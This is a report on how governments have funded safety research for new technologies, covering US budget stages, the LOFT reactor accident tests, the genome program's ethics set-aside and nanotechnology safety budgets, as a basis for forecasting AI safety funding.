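# How governments have funded safety research on new technologies, and what the record suggests for AI safety

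## What a funding commitment is and how past ones can inform a forecast

Governments have often funded research in response to an alarming technology or a new threat. The United States paid for tests of reactor accidents as nuclear power grew, for biodefense after the anthrax letters of 2001, and for vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety research here means work on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, keeping them under human control and limiting the harm they can do. A forecaster who thinks public funding for this research might jump needs to estimate how soon a government would pay out a large sum after suddenly approving it, and how much of the money would do any good.

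Answering either question requires clear definitions of "votes" and "goes out". Politicians, agencies and journalists use "funding" for several different events, which can be years apart, and the amount can shrink between any two of them.

### From announcement to payment

Announcing funding doesn't commit the government to provide it. A president can put a sum in a budget request and a senator can put one in a bill, but neither act lets an agency award grants. The next step is authorization, a law that permits a program and may name a sum but provides no money. Readers can reliably recognize an authorization by its wording. The guide to budget terms from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, gives the phrase "there is authorized to be appropriated". Congress still has to pass another law to supply the money, and it may supply much less. The National Science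 Foundation (NSF), a large US funder of basic research, had an authorization of $15.6 billion for fiscal year 2024 but received about $9 billion, according to Good Science Project's *US science agencies have money; can they spend it?*. The authorization was some 70% higher than the amount received.

Funding comes through an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit money from the treasury. Congress is supposed to pass twelve of these before each fiscal year starts on October 1 (fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026). Some laws both permit a program and fund it, using the words "there is hereby appropriated", and these count as appropriations for the money they provide.

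After the president signs an appropriation, the agency cannot spend the money until the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, releases it. Outsiders tend to miss this step, which officials call apportionment. The law gives the office 30 days to release the money, as R&D World explained when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was waiting for its 2026 funds.

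The agency can then make an obligation, which is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed grant or contract. The outlay is the payment itself. It often comes years after the obligation because, for example, a university draws on a four-year grant as it pays its researchers.

In the CBO working paper *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) measured how long agencies take to pay out the money Congress appropriates. Using agencies' budget reports, they divided each year's payments by the appropriation that funded them and averaged the results over several years. About three-quarters of federal research money is paid out in the first two years, and the last of it takes up to seven. The pace varies widely between accounts. NASA pays out nearly 60% of its deep space exploration money in the year of the appropriation and almost all of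 it within the following three years. NSF pays out less than 20% of its basic research money in the first year and takes about seven years to pay out all of it.

### How long the money lasts, and how it can stop

An appropriation also determines how long an agency has to obligate the money. *Appropriations Duration of Availability* (Aherne, 2024), a guide from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes one-year, multi-year and no-year money. One-year money is the default, and the agency must obligate it by September 30 of the fiscal year. Multi-year money has a later deadline, so a sum for fiscal year 2024 that lasts until September 30, 2025 is "two-year" money. No-year money, which Congress marks "to remain available until expended", has no deadline and suits long construction projects. These limits apply to obligations, so payments on a grant that the agency signed in time can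 continue afterwards. Five fiscal years after the deadline to obligate the money, the account closes and any money left in it is canceled, even if the agency had obligated it, according to CRS's *Expiration and Cancellation of Unobligated Funds*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that such cancellations made up a small part of all budget authority in fiscal years 2009 to 2019.

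The deadline matters more for its effect on timing. NIH must commit most of its money within the fiscal year. After months of disruption in fiscal year 2025, it obligated $18.5 billion, over half of what it needed to commit, between July and September, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC (2026)). It did this partly by committing several years of a grant's cost at once, which uses up an appropriation quickly but leaves less for other projects that year. The next year began just as slowly. *What is "Slow Spending?"*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU), reports that NIH had committed 15% of its $38 billion for grants and contracts by the middle of fiscal year 2026. With three months left, AAMC found that about half of the outside research budget was still uncommitted. A forecaster could therefore draw opposite conclusions about NIH from the June and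 October figures.

If Congress has not passed the annual funding laws by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that in most cases keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level. CRS's *Continuing Resolutions* counts 207 of them between fiscal years 1977 and 2025. Congress has used at least one in all but three fiscal years since 1977, and on average the stopgaps covered 118 days before the regular laws were complete. They affect new programs more than existing ones, because they normally bar agencies from starting activities that had no money the year before. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that at the end of November 2026 the government was running on a stopgap due to end on December 11, with the twelve annual bills unfinished. A new AI safety program in those bills would still have been waiting for funding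 two months into the fiscal year.

Supplemental appropriations don't have to wait for the annual spending bills. They add money to what Congress has already approved, often for an emergency. Congress passed four such laws for the coronavirus pandemic in 2020. Whether AI safety money came in a supplemental or in the annual bills could by itself move the start by several months.

Congress can also take money back through a rescission, a law that cancels money already appropriated. In 2025, for example, it agreed to cancel roughly $9 billion, according to Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026). The president may ask for a rescission and freeze the money for 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress does nothing, the president has to release the money, but when the request comes in the last weeks of the fiscal year, the money expires during the wait.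 People call this a "pocket rescission", although no law cancels the money. President Trump used one on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025 and tried to use one on more than $800 million of domestic spending in September 2026, and GAO considers the practice illegal, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

British funding goes through similar stages under other names. A spending review sets limits for each department, usually for several years. The Budget, the finance minister's yearly statement on tax and spending, can change those limits, and ministers often use it to announce new sums. Legal authority comes later, when the House of Commons approves the Estimates (the departments' detailed requests) and Parliament passes an act to supply the money. Supplementary Estimates serve roughly the same purpose as a US supplemental. Because a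 British government with a majority can count on winning these votes, a figure in a spending review predicts the eventual funding much better than a US authorization does.

### One program, 90% spent or 30% spent

A hypothetical program shows how much the choice of stage matters. Congress appropriates $100 million for AI safety grants, available for two years, and the law takes effect on the first day of the fiscal year. The agency has to hire staff, write a call for proposals and find reviewers, so it signs only $30 million of grants in the first year. It signs another $60 million in the second year, and the remaining $10 million expires.

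| Fiscal year | New obligations ($m) | Outlays ($m) | Total obligated so far ($m) | Total paid so far ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 25 | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

At the end of the second year the agency can truthfully announce that it has spent 90% of the money, meaning obligations. A critic can reply, just as truthfully, that it has spent 30%, meaning outlays. Other figures are available to anyone who wants them. Divide payments by signed grants and the answer is 33%. If the authorization had named $250 million, the program has committed 36% of what its sponsors once promised. (These outlays are slower than the federal average of three-quarters in two years, and closer to the pace of NSF's basic research.)

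### Forecasting from a reference class

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in a 1979 paper on intuitive prediction that people forecast a project from its own details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later described making this mistake on a team writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they would finish in about two years, but it took them eight. After they had guessed, Kahneman asked one member about comparable teams he knew of, and the member recalled that around 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years.

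A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that group, or its typical size or delay. The forecaster starts with the base rate and then adjusts for what is special about the new case, but only as far as such details have helped to predict outcomes before. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure in which the forecaster picks a reference class, works out the spread of its results, and estimates where the new project probably falls within it. In his 2004 guidance for the UK transport department, he advised railway planners to raise their cost estimates by 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, and by 57% for an 80% chance.

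Flyvbjerg had dozens of railways to draw on. Sudden increases in safety research are rarer and less alike, so the choice of which past cases to compare is the weak point of any forecast about them. Kahneman and Tversky recognized the trade-off. A broad class contains plenty of outcomes, but many have little to do with the new case, while a narrow class fits better but may contain as few as three cases. All federal civilian research is a broad class, and CBO can measure precisely how fast the money is spent, but most of it goes to programs that already have staff, reviewers and applicants. Even with so much data, the main errors in CBO's 1984 to 2021 projections of spending under annual appropriations came from misjudging how fast agencies would spend. The narrow class is new safety programs that began after an alarm, and these are decades apart.

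The choice of reference class also leaves room for wishful thinking. Someone who hopes that AI safety money would be spent quickly and get results can pick Covid-19 vaccines as the precedent, and a sceptic can pick carbon capture plants. The method rules out neither choice, which is a reason to try several classes and see how much the forecast changes.

Any list of well-known programs is also biased because it omits the alarms after which no legislature voted for funding, which makes governments look quicker and more generous than they are. This could greatly distort an estimate of how likely a legislature is to vote for funding at all. It has little effect on an estimate of how fast money is spent after a law passes, because that question already assumes a vote.

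### Measuring speed and results

Two intervals make it possible to compare the speed of very different programs. One is the number of months from trigger to law. The trigger is the event or warning after which a government commits money, and the interval ends at the first appropriation, even if an announcement or authorization came earlier. Dating the trigger takes some judgment. The anthrax letters can be dated by their postmarks, but worry about reactor accidents built up over years, so the length of that interval depends on the choice of starting date.

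The other interval is the number of months from the law's enactment until half the money is obligated. The halfway point is more useful than the date of full obligation because the last few percent can be delayed for unrelated reasons. Obligations are a better measure than outlays because the agency controls them, while outlays depend on how fast grantees work. In the invented program, an even flow of grants within each year would put the halfway point 16 months after the law. If half of the second year's grants went out in its last three months, as happens when agencies rush to award grants in September, the halfway point would move to about 18 months. Records for old programs are often not this detailed, so the date of the first large awards has to serve as a rough substitute.

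Results are harder to assess than speed. We assess them with three questions, which we call the results tests: was the promised result delivered, was it used, and what did auditors or reviewers find? Suppose a program promises a test that detects whether an AI system is hiding some of its abilities. The result is delivered if the test exists and works, and it is used if developers or regulators run the test and act on what they learn. Auditors check whether the money went where the law intended, and outside scientists judge whether the work was sound. The three answers can easily differ. For example, researchers can deliver an excellent test that no company runs, or an agency with spotless accounts can pay for research that nobody needed.

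CBO's *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development Affects the Economy* (2025) gives some reasons why a single figure, such as "60% of the money was spent well", can't summarize the record of past commitments. Research raises productivity on average, but some projects do far better than the average, some have no effect, and some have a different aim, such as longer lives. CBO also expects the gains from a research payment to grow for 15 years and last for nearly three decades, so a score in year three would mostly reflect administrative work.

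Counting successful projects does not help much either. Suppose only 5 of 100 projects in one program deliver anything, but one of them produces a test that prevents a serious accident. In another program, 80 of 100 projects deliver the report they promised, but nobody acts on any of the reports. The first program is the better use of money despite its lower success rate. Protective measures are also hard to judge by whether they were used, since a vaccine stockpile that nobody ever opens may still have been worth buying. Finally, no audit of the grants can establish what would have happened without the money.

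### Three kinds of case

The past cases fall into three kinds, and each bears on a different part of the forecast.

Past safety research on new technologies is the closest in purpose to AI safety research. It includes reactor accident tests and work on the social and health effects of genome science and nanotechnology. Some of this work was funded through a set-aside, a fixed share of a larger budget reserved for one purpose. These cases are the best evidence on whether findings reached the people who design a technology or write its rules. They are less informative about sudden funding increases, since a set-aside grows with the larger budget and need not follow an alarm.

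Protective technology is technology a government pays for to counter a threat, such as drugs and vaccines against anthrax or Covid-19, or industrial plants that capture carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. The first results test is comparatively easy to apply here, because a vaccine either protects people or does not. These cases show how fast officials can commit very large sums when they know what they want to buy. AI safety fits this pattern only partly. A government could order secure computing facilities or a set of tests for dangerous abilities, but nobody can yet write the specification for an AI system that is safe in general.

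General research surges, such as the doubling of the NIH budget from 1998 to 2003 and the stimulus grants of 2009, were not aimed at a single danger. They are useful as evidence of absorptive capacity, meaning how much new money a field can use before the extra goes mostly to higher prices or weaker projects. NIH already had reviewers, laboratories and many applicants when its budget rose. A younger field has fewer of all three, so problems that took years to appear in medical research could plausibly appear sooner in AI safety, and at a much lower level of funding.

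## Research on nuclear reactor accidents in the United States, 1960s to 1980s

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and decided which plants were safe enough to license. Its reactor development division controlled the money for safety research. The regulatory staff needed the findings to judge license applications but had no research budget of their own, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of the laboratory's history. They also had no funding reserved for them, unlike later researchers on the social effects of genome science.

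The most expensive experiment of the period was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in the Idaho desert built so that operators could deliberately cut off its cooling water. Congress authorized it in July 1963. The operators ran the first test with nuclear heat in December 1978, when dozens of commercial reactors already relied on the kind of emergency cooling that LOFT was built to check.

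### Loss-of-coolant accidents

In the reactors that US utilities were buying, water carries heat away from the fuel and also slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops and the water flashes to steam, which is too thin to slow the neutrons, so the chain reaction stops. But the radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is a small percentage of the reactor's normal output, but it is enough to melt the fuel and its cladding, the metal tubes around it. In the worst case, molten fuel melts through the steel reactor vessel, and steam pressure breaks the containment, the outer structure meant to hold in the radioactivity.

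An emergency core cooling system forces replacement water onto the fuel before it overheats. The water has to enter a vessel from which steam is rushing out, and in the early 1960s nobody had tested whether it would reach the fuel in a large reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied mainly on containment and on keeping plants away from cities. A New Jersey utility announced a 515-megawatt plant in 1963, and by 1965 manufacturers were designing 1,000-megawatt plants, which would produce far more decay heat. Utilities also wanted to build plants closer to their customers.

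### Fifteen years from law to test

No event clearly prompted the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), which the AEC began planning in 1962. Part of the reason for it was commercial. Engineers knew so little about loss-of-coolant accidents that regulators insisted on cautious designs and remote sites, which made nuclear power more expensive. Better data might have allowed regulators to relax these requirements. GAO's *Cost, Schedule, and Design Aspects of Selected Atomic Energy Commission Construction Projects* (1971) gives this reasoning for the project's authorization.

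The original plan ended with a single destructive test. Operators would break an 18-inch pipe, withhold the emergency water and let the core melt while instruments tracked the radioactive material. Each later estimate moved the date back:

| Date of estimate | Construction cost ($m) | Facility complete | First nuclear test or operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–64 | 17.6 | March 1966 | Winter of 1968 |
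| 1970–71 | 35.0 | June 1972 | By December 1973 |
| Early 1976 | – | – | About September 1977 |
| What happened | – | 1976 | December 1978 |

Ordinary construction trouble caused some of the delay. The preliminary design ran about nine months late. Workers then found a bed of lava rock under the site of the containment vessel, and engineers needed about 18 months to solve the design problems this caused. In 1965 they also had to redo the safety studies, because commercial reactors were going to use cladding made of zircaloy, a zirconium alloy, instead of stainless steel.

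Disagreement about LOFT's purpose caused further delay. Milton Shaw, who had run the AEC's reactor development division since late 1964, was a former aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the navy's nuclear program. He thought that good engineering should make a meltdown impossible, and that studying one moment by moment was a waste of money. In May 1967 he canceled the destructive test and redirected LOFT toward studying emergency cooling. The change had a sound technical basis, since manufacturers had come to depend on emergency cooling more than on containment, but it forced designers to start almost from scratch.

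Shaw also imposed quality standards like the navy's. He argued that nobody could reproduce results obtained with the wrong parts. He had an example at the same Idaho site, where workers on another test reactor had ruined a coolant pipe by over-pressurizing it, which set that project back millions of dollars and a year. They later discovered that the drives for the reactor's sixteen control cylinders had been installed backwards. Idaho's scientists asked why a short experiment in an empty desert needed to meet the standards of a submarine. Some suppliers refused to bid for the work, and most construction on the site stopped from May 1968 to October 1970.

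By June 1970 the construction estimate for LOFT had doubled, and the AEC's expected operating spending before completion had risen from about $19 million to $48 million. Congress covered the extra construction cost with additional appropriations, helped by savings on other projects, so a congressional refusal to fund the project can't explain the delay. The AEC did hold back some of the appropriated money, according to Idaho National Laboratory. In November 1970, more than seven years after the law, LOFT was 59% complete. Percentage of completion is only a rough substitute for obligations, but this pace is clearly much slower than the average rate at which federal research money is obligated.

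### The cooling tests of 1970–71 and the hearings

While LOFT was still unfinished, a cheaper device at the same site, called Semiscale, produced the finding that changed the rules. Semiscale was a mock reactor with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Engineers opened a break in a pipe, let the hot water escape and turned on the emergency cooling. In a series of tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure unexpectedly kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break. Semiscale was too crude a model of a power plant to prove that a real cooling system would fail, but the AEC could no longer assume that one would work.

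The AEC published stricter "interim acceptance criteria" on June 29, 1971, about three months after the last test of the series, and put them into effect without the usual comment period. It hoped to avoid a public argument that might slow orders for new plants. By December it was already considering amendments, according to *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advised the AEC on reactor hazards.

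The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened a formal rulemaking on November 30, 1971, and held about six months of hearing sessions between January 1972 and July 1973. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) recounts that Daniel Ford, one of the AEC's main critics, testified in August 1972 that many scientists in its own laboratories disagreed with its official position. The final rule, issued in December 1973, limited the temperature of the fuel cladding in an accident to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Its Appendix K prescribed pessimistic assumptions for the calculations that utilities had to submit.

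The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked the AEC to shut down twenty reactors or cut their power, arguing that the interim criteria were inadequate. The AEC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

The Semiscale tests suggest that an agency can check a technology it promotes. The AEC funded the tests, its contractors reported the unfavorable results in Washington, and the rules became stricter within months. But the regulators who most needed LOFT could not order its construction to resume, and they wrote the 1973 rule without any results from it.

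### The breeder and the charge of neglect

Shaw's main interest was the breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses. Some people in Idaho believed he was taking LOFT's money to pay for it. The AEC did rank the breeder above LOFT. GAO's *Problems in Developing the Atomic Energy Commission's Fast Flux Test Facility* describes the test facility, built to test breeder fuel, as the highest-priority project in the civilian power reactor program. Congress authorized $87.5 million for it, five times LOFT's original price. By 1975 the estimated cost had reached $933 million, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975).

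The AEC had a different explanation for LOFT's delays. It told GAO that the first contractor, Phillips Petroleum, had submitted unacceptable design documents, that too many people had shared responsibility for the project, and that the redesign would allow tests that mattered more for the reactors then under construction. It defended the stricter engineering as the cheapest course in the long run. It had replaced the contractor in June 1969 and put a special assistant at headquarters in charge of LOFT.

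GAO listed the redesigns, the stricter engineering and the management problems as causes of delay, but not a transfer of money to the breeder. However, much of its account came from the AEC, and the Idaho scientists who blamed Shaw had jobs at stake, with layoffs continuing into 1971. It therefore remains unproven that the breeder took LOFT's money. There is a much stronger case that the breeder took priority over LOFT, because Shaw was responsible for both projects and nobody with a duty to put safety first had a say in how he divided his attention.

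### Safety research after 1975 and after Three Mile Island

Congress split the AEC into two agencies. From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) developed them. The NRC got its own research office, but the law confined it to "confirmatory" research, meaning checks on safety claims, and Congress did not intend it to build its own laboratories. The NRC therefore ran LOFT's experiments in an ERDA facility, with an ERDA contractor.

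Under an agreement of August 1975, the NRC designed the tests and had technical control of them, while ERDA kept authority over the contractor and site safety. GAO's *Development of Interagency Relationships in the Regulation of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (1976) warned that the lack of a procedure for settling disputes between the two agencies could affect LOFT's cost and schedule. The NRC's negotiator thought the terms were the best available because ERDA managed the facilities. Independence had given the NRC a budget and a program, but it still depended on the developers at ERDA for equipment.

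On March 28, 1979, less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, causing a small leak. Misled by their instruments, the operators made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. LOFT had concentrated on a different kind of accident, the sudden break of the largest pipe, which engineers regarded as the worst case.

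The laboratory could respond quickly because it already had the machines and the staff. Within 24 hours of the first questions about a hydrogen bubble in the damaged reactor, engineers had altered Semiscale's pipes to imitate it, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, and their results helped calm fears of an explosion. On May 30, two months after the accident, LOFT ran its first small-break test, without nuclear heat. Another 25 tests followed on small breaks, equipment failures and similar events.

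In July 1980, sixteen months after the country's worst commercial reactor accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own advisers were already planning for the end of LOFT, its largest experiment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) supported full funding through 1982 but advised closing LOFT after that unless industry took it over, mainly because the committee expected it to have done its work for the NRC by then. LOFT was the largest single expenditure in the safety research budget, according to the committee. It cost about $50 million a year to operate, almost regardless of the number of tests, so one year cost nearly three times the original construction estimate (before inflation). The NRC's *Report of the LOFT special review group* (1981) recommended one more year.

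Foreign governments kept the facility open. In early 1982 the US Department of Energy, which had inherited ERDA's laboratories, asked the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to organize a joint program. Nine countries joined at first, and the program had a budget of $91.2 million. The first test took place in February 1983. In the last, in July 1985, researchers deliberately melted a bundle of fuel, in a limited version of the test that Shaw had canceled eighteen years earlier.

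### What LOFT found and how regulators used it

In the first nuclear test, operators simulated a complete break of a main coolant pipe. The computer model had predicted that the fuel would reach 1,350°F and that cooling would return within 90 seconds. The fuel peaked at about 1,000°F, and cooling returned in 44 seconds. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the peak in the next large-break test, in May 1979, was also lower than predicted, by about 100°C.

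Henry Kendall, a physicist with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, called the first test meaningless because LOFT had less than 2% of a typical plant's output, Time reported. LOFT's scientists replied that nobody has to crash an airliner into a building to test its safety. Kendall's objection had some merit for fuel temperatures, because water wetted the fuel in LOFT's short core again soon after the break and cooled it early. The OECD LOFT Project (1990) considered this effect likely to matter much less in a full-size reactor. In the first test, the hottest fuel rod also produced only about half the heat per meter that LOFT could reach.

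A more severe test in 1982 is better evidence of the safety margin than the 1978 test. It followed the accident conditions in Appendix K, and some of the fuel rods did not get the early cooling. The peak temperature was 1,479°F, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982), far hotter than in 1978 but still about 700°F below the legal limit.

LOFT was more useful for checking the computer codes that predict how a full-size plant would behave. Shaw had chosen this purpose for it in the early 1970s, and by that standard it delivered the promised result. Industry widely adopted codes developed and tested at the Idaho site, such as RELAP5, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*. LOFT only partly fulfilled its original promise, to show what escapes when a core melts, and did so about seventeen years late. The Senate's Committee on Government Operations was still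 asking in 1976 why LOFT was not a meltdown experiment, and GAO's *This Country's Most Expensive Light Water Reactor Safety Test Facility* (1976) collects five consultants' answers.

The findings were incorporated into the cooling rule in September 1988, three years after LOFT's last test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the 2,200°F limit but let utilities choose how to show that they met the rule's limits. They could keep using the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K or calculate the accident realistically, provided that they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Regulators could accept realistic calculations only if they knew how far the codes were likely to be wrong, which they could judge by comparing the codes' results with experiments such as LOFT's. A later NRC review credited the large-break tests with a major effect on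 the understanding of these accidents. The new rule let some plants run at higher power or arrange their fuel more freely. This was close to the AEC's hope in 1963 that better data from LOFT would justify less costly rules.

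## Safety shares in the genome and nanotechnology programs

At the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulators who needed safety research depended on a reactor developer to pay for it. A set-aside, which reserves part of a program's budget for a given purpose, avoids this problem, at least on paper. The Human Genome Project, the effort from 1990 to 2003 to sequence all human DNA, had a set-aside for research on its social effects. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates US research on materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a meter, never had one. Its annual budget report includes a figure for safety research, which readers can easily mistake for a commitment.

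No accident or attack prompted the genome or nanotechnology programs, but both provide good evidence about whether safety funding lasts and who decides what counts as safety research.

### Watson's announcement and the 5% minimum

In October 1988, NIH held a press conference to introduce James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, as head of its new genome office. Prompted by a reporter's question, he promised money to study the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (2009) says he "unilaterally set aside 3 to 5 percent" of the budget. Watson said DNA already raised privacy problems and added, "We should devote real money to discussing these issues", according to the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995).

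People who ran or studied the program have speculated ever since about Watson's motive. He may have worried about harm, or he may have wanted to keep public fear from costing the project its funding. Jean McEwen, who later directed the program, thought it had started "almost as an afterthought", according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that grew out of Watson's office.

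Watson could act without a new law because he was dividing up money that Congress was already providing for the genome project. The program, known as ELSI, formally began in 1990. Watson had created the set-aside with one answer to a reporter, and a director could presumably have ended it as easily. In 1993, the year after Watson left, Congress removed that risk by requiring NIH to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its genome project budget on this research. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* seems to date the requirement to 1990, but NHGRI's date of 1993 fits better with *Adapt or perish?*, which describes a share that started at 3% and rose to 5%.

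ELSI received little money in absolute terms. NIH's genome budget grew from about $60 million in fiscal year 1990 to about $370 million in 2003, so a 5% share would have grown from $3 million a year to nearly $19 million. NIH spent roughly $2.7 billion on the project over those fourteen years, which puts ELSI's total between about $80 million (at 3%) and $140 million (at 5%). That is about what it cost to run the LOFT reactor for two or three years, without adjusting for inflation. According to NHGRI, the Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, also reserved part of its own funds.

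*Adapt or perish?* points out that even this modest amount made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. Few scholars worked on these questions in 1990, and the field developed around the grants.

*We have never been ELSI researchers* quotes the program's two official goals, which were to help people understand the implications of the genome project and to define the main problems and "develop policy options to address them". The program's early grants concentrated on the privacy and fair use of genetic information, the introduction of genetic tests into medical care, the conduct of genetics research, and the education of doctors and the public.

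Some of this work produced clear results that doctors used. From 1991 the program paid for pilot studies on how to offer people a test that shows whether they carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited lung disease. An expert panel that NIH convened in 1997 drew on these studies when it recommended offering the test to couples who were expecting or planning a baby. In 2001 the professional colleges of American obstetricians and geneticists adopted similar advice.

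### The missing route into policy

The goal of developing policy options caused more trouble. Grants paid professors to publish, and a working group of outside experts advised NIH and the Department of Energy. But neither agency had power over insurance or employment law, and those who did were not obliged to read the grantees' work.

As early as 1992, the House Committee on Government Operations complained that the program had no reliable way of turning research into policy and called for an independent advisory body. Kathi Hanna's chapter on ELSI in *Society's Choices* is subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?". In 1996 an evaluation committee appointed by the two agencies concluded that a small working group could not both guide a research program and make national policy. It advised the agencies to move the policy work to the health secretary's office. They disbanded the working group the next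 year and replaced it with a group that planned research, and the health department set up its own advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998.

According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher thought ELSI spent too much effort on the distant social consequences of genetics and too little on steering the research itself. He also thought that a program housed inside the genome project could not criticize it independently. The first criticism seems a little unfair to the program's managers, since neither of its official goals was to steer the research. The second is harder to answer. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* describes NHGRI as still a primary source of support for the field, so scholars who might criticize the institute apply to it for grants. This can matter even if nobody suppresses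 a finding, because applicants can guess which questions will be welcome.

The same paper uses the term "the ELSI hypothesis" for the program's underlying assumption that reserving a share of the genome budget was the best way to get well-informed policy on the genome.

### Credit for the genetic discrimination law

Supporters of the hypothesis can point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which President George W. Bush signed in May 2008. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse coverage or set premiums, and employers from using it in hiring and firing. Fair use of genetic information had been one of ELSI's priorities from the start. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* claims more broadly that the field's work led to "a number of policy changes".

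Some documents support the claim. In 1993 a task force of the ELSI working group advised against letting health insurers use genetic information to deny people coverage. In 1995 the working group and a federal breast cancer initiative published recommendations in the journal *Science* for banning the practice. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a federal bill later that year, and in 1996 Congress included limited protection for members of group health plans in a broader insurance law. Recommendations on employment followed in 1997.

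However, legislators were already acting without much help from ELSI. Wisconsin restricted health insurers' use of genetic tests in 1991, before the program's first grantees had published much, and most states had some law of this kind by 2008. Patient groups and Francis Collins, Watson's successor, campaigned for the federal law for more than a decade. The Senate passed versions of it unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but both times the House leadership let the bill die. It became law only in 2008, after control of the House had changed in the 2006 elections. The case for the law was much the same then as in 1995, so research can't explain the timing.

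The law doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, although ELSI scholars wrote about those markets too.

ELSI probably deserves some credit for getting the issue onto the agenda early and for the content of the proposals. It deserves little credit for the law's passage and none for its date. The working group and officials at the genome institute did the most to connect the research to legislation, although most of the 5% went to grant holders. For a few years, they gave the program a weak form of the route into policy that reviewers found missing, at a low cost compared with the grants.

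### The nanotechnology safety budget from 2006 to 2026

The safety questions about nanotechnology were more like those about a new chemical. Very small particles can enter cells, and some may cross from the blood into the brain. A material that is harmless in lumps may be toxic as a fine powder. Companies were selling clothing, sunscreen and food packaging with nanoscale ingredients while researchers were still working out how to measure exposure to them.

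The National Nanotechnology Initiative started in fiscal year 2001 and has no research money of its own. Each agency decides what to fund, and the White House publishes the total they report. Agencies began reporting safety research separately only in fiscal year 2005, after concern about the risks had grown. The official definition of safety research covers projects whose "primary purpose" is to understand and address risks to health and the environment.

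| Fiscal year | Safety research ($m) | Share of all federal nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 3% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 3% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 4% |
| 2009 | 74.5 | 4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 5% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1% |

The figures up to 2010 come from GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) and leave out $12 million of stimulus money in 2009. The later figures come from the latest annual report, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). They cover "responsible development", which replaced the older safety category and may have different boundaries.

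Between 2006 and 2010 the safety budget more than doubled, and it still doubled after adjusting for inflation. Part of the growth came from counting more agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission first appeared in the figures in 2009, with $6.7 million between them, slightly more than the whole increase from 2008 to 2009. The FDA had already paid for 15 projects on the risks of nanomaterials between 2004 and 2007, but the official total left them out.

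Federal spending on nanotechnology research grew from $1.9 billion in 2010 to $2.25 billion in 2024, but spending on safety fell by about 40%, even before adjusting for inflation. The 2026 budget request would cut nanotechnology research by about a third from the 2025 level, and the safety category by more than two-thirds. Nanotechnology funding for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies hazards to workers, would fall from $8 million to zero.

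Congress can ignore the request. But if a law had fixed safety research at its 2025 share of 2.3%, the request would have had to include about $33 million for it, more than twice the actual $15.5 million. A law protected ELSI's share in this way from 1993.

In 2008, Congress considered a bill that would have done something similar for nanotechnology by reserving at least 10% of the initiative's budget for safety research. Ten percent of the 2006 budget was about $130 million. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had helped coordinate the government's work on nanotechnology risks, supported the minimum in his testimony. The bill never became law.

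### Which projects counted as safety research

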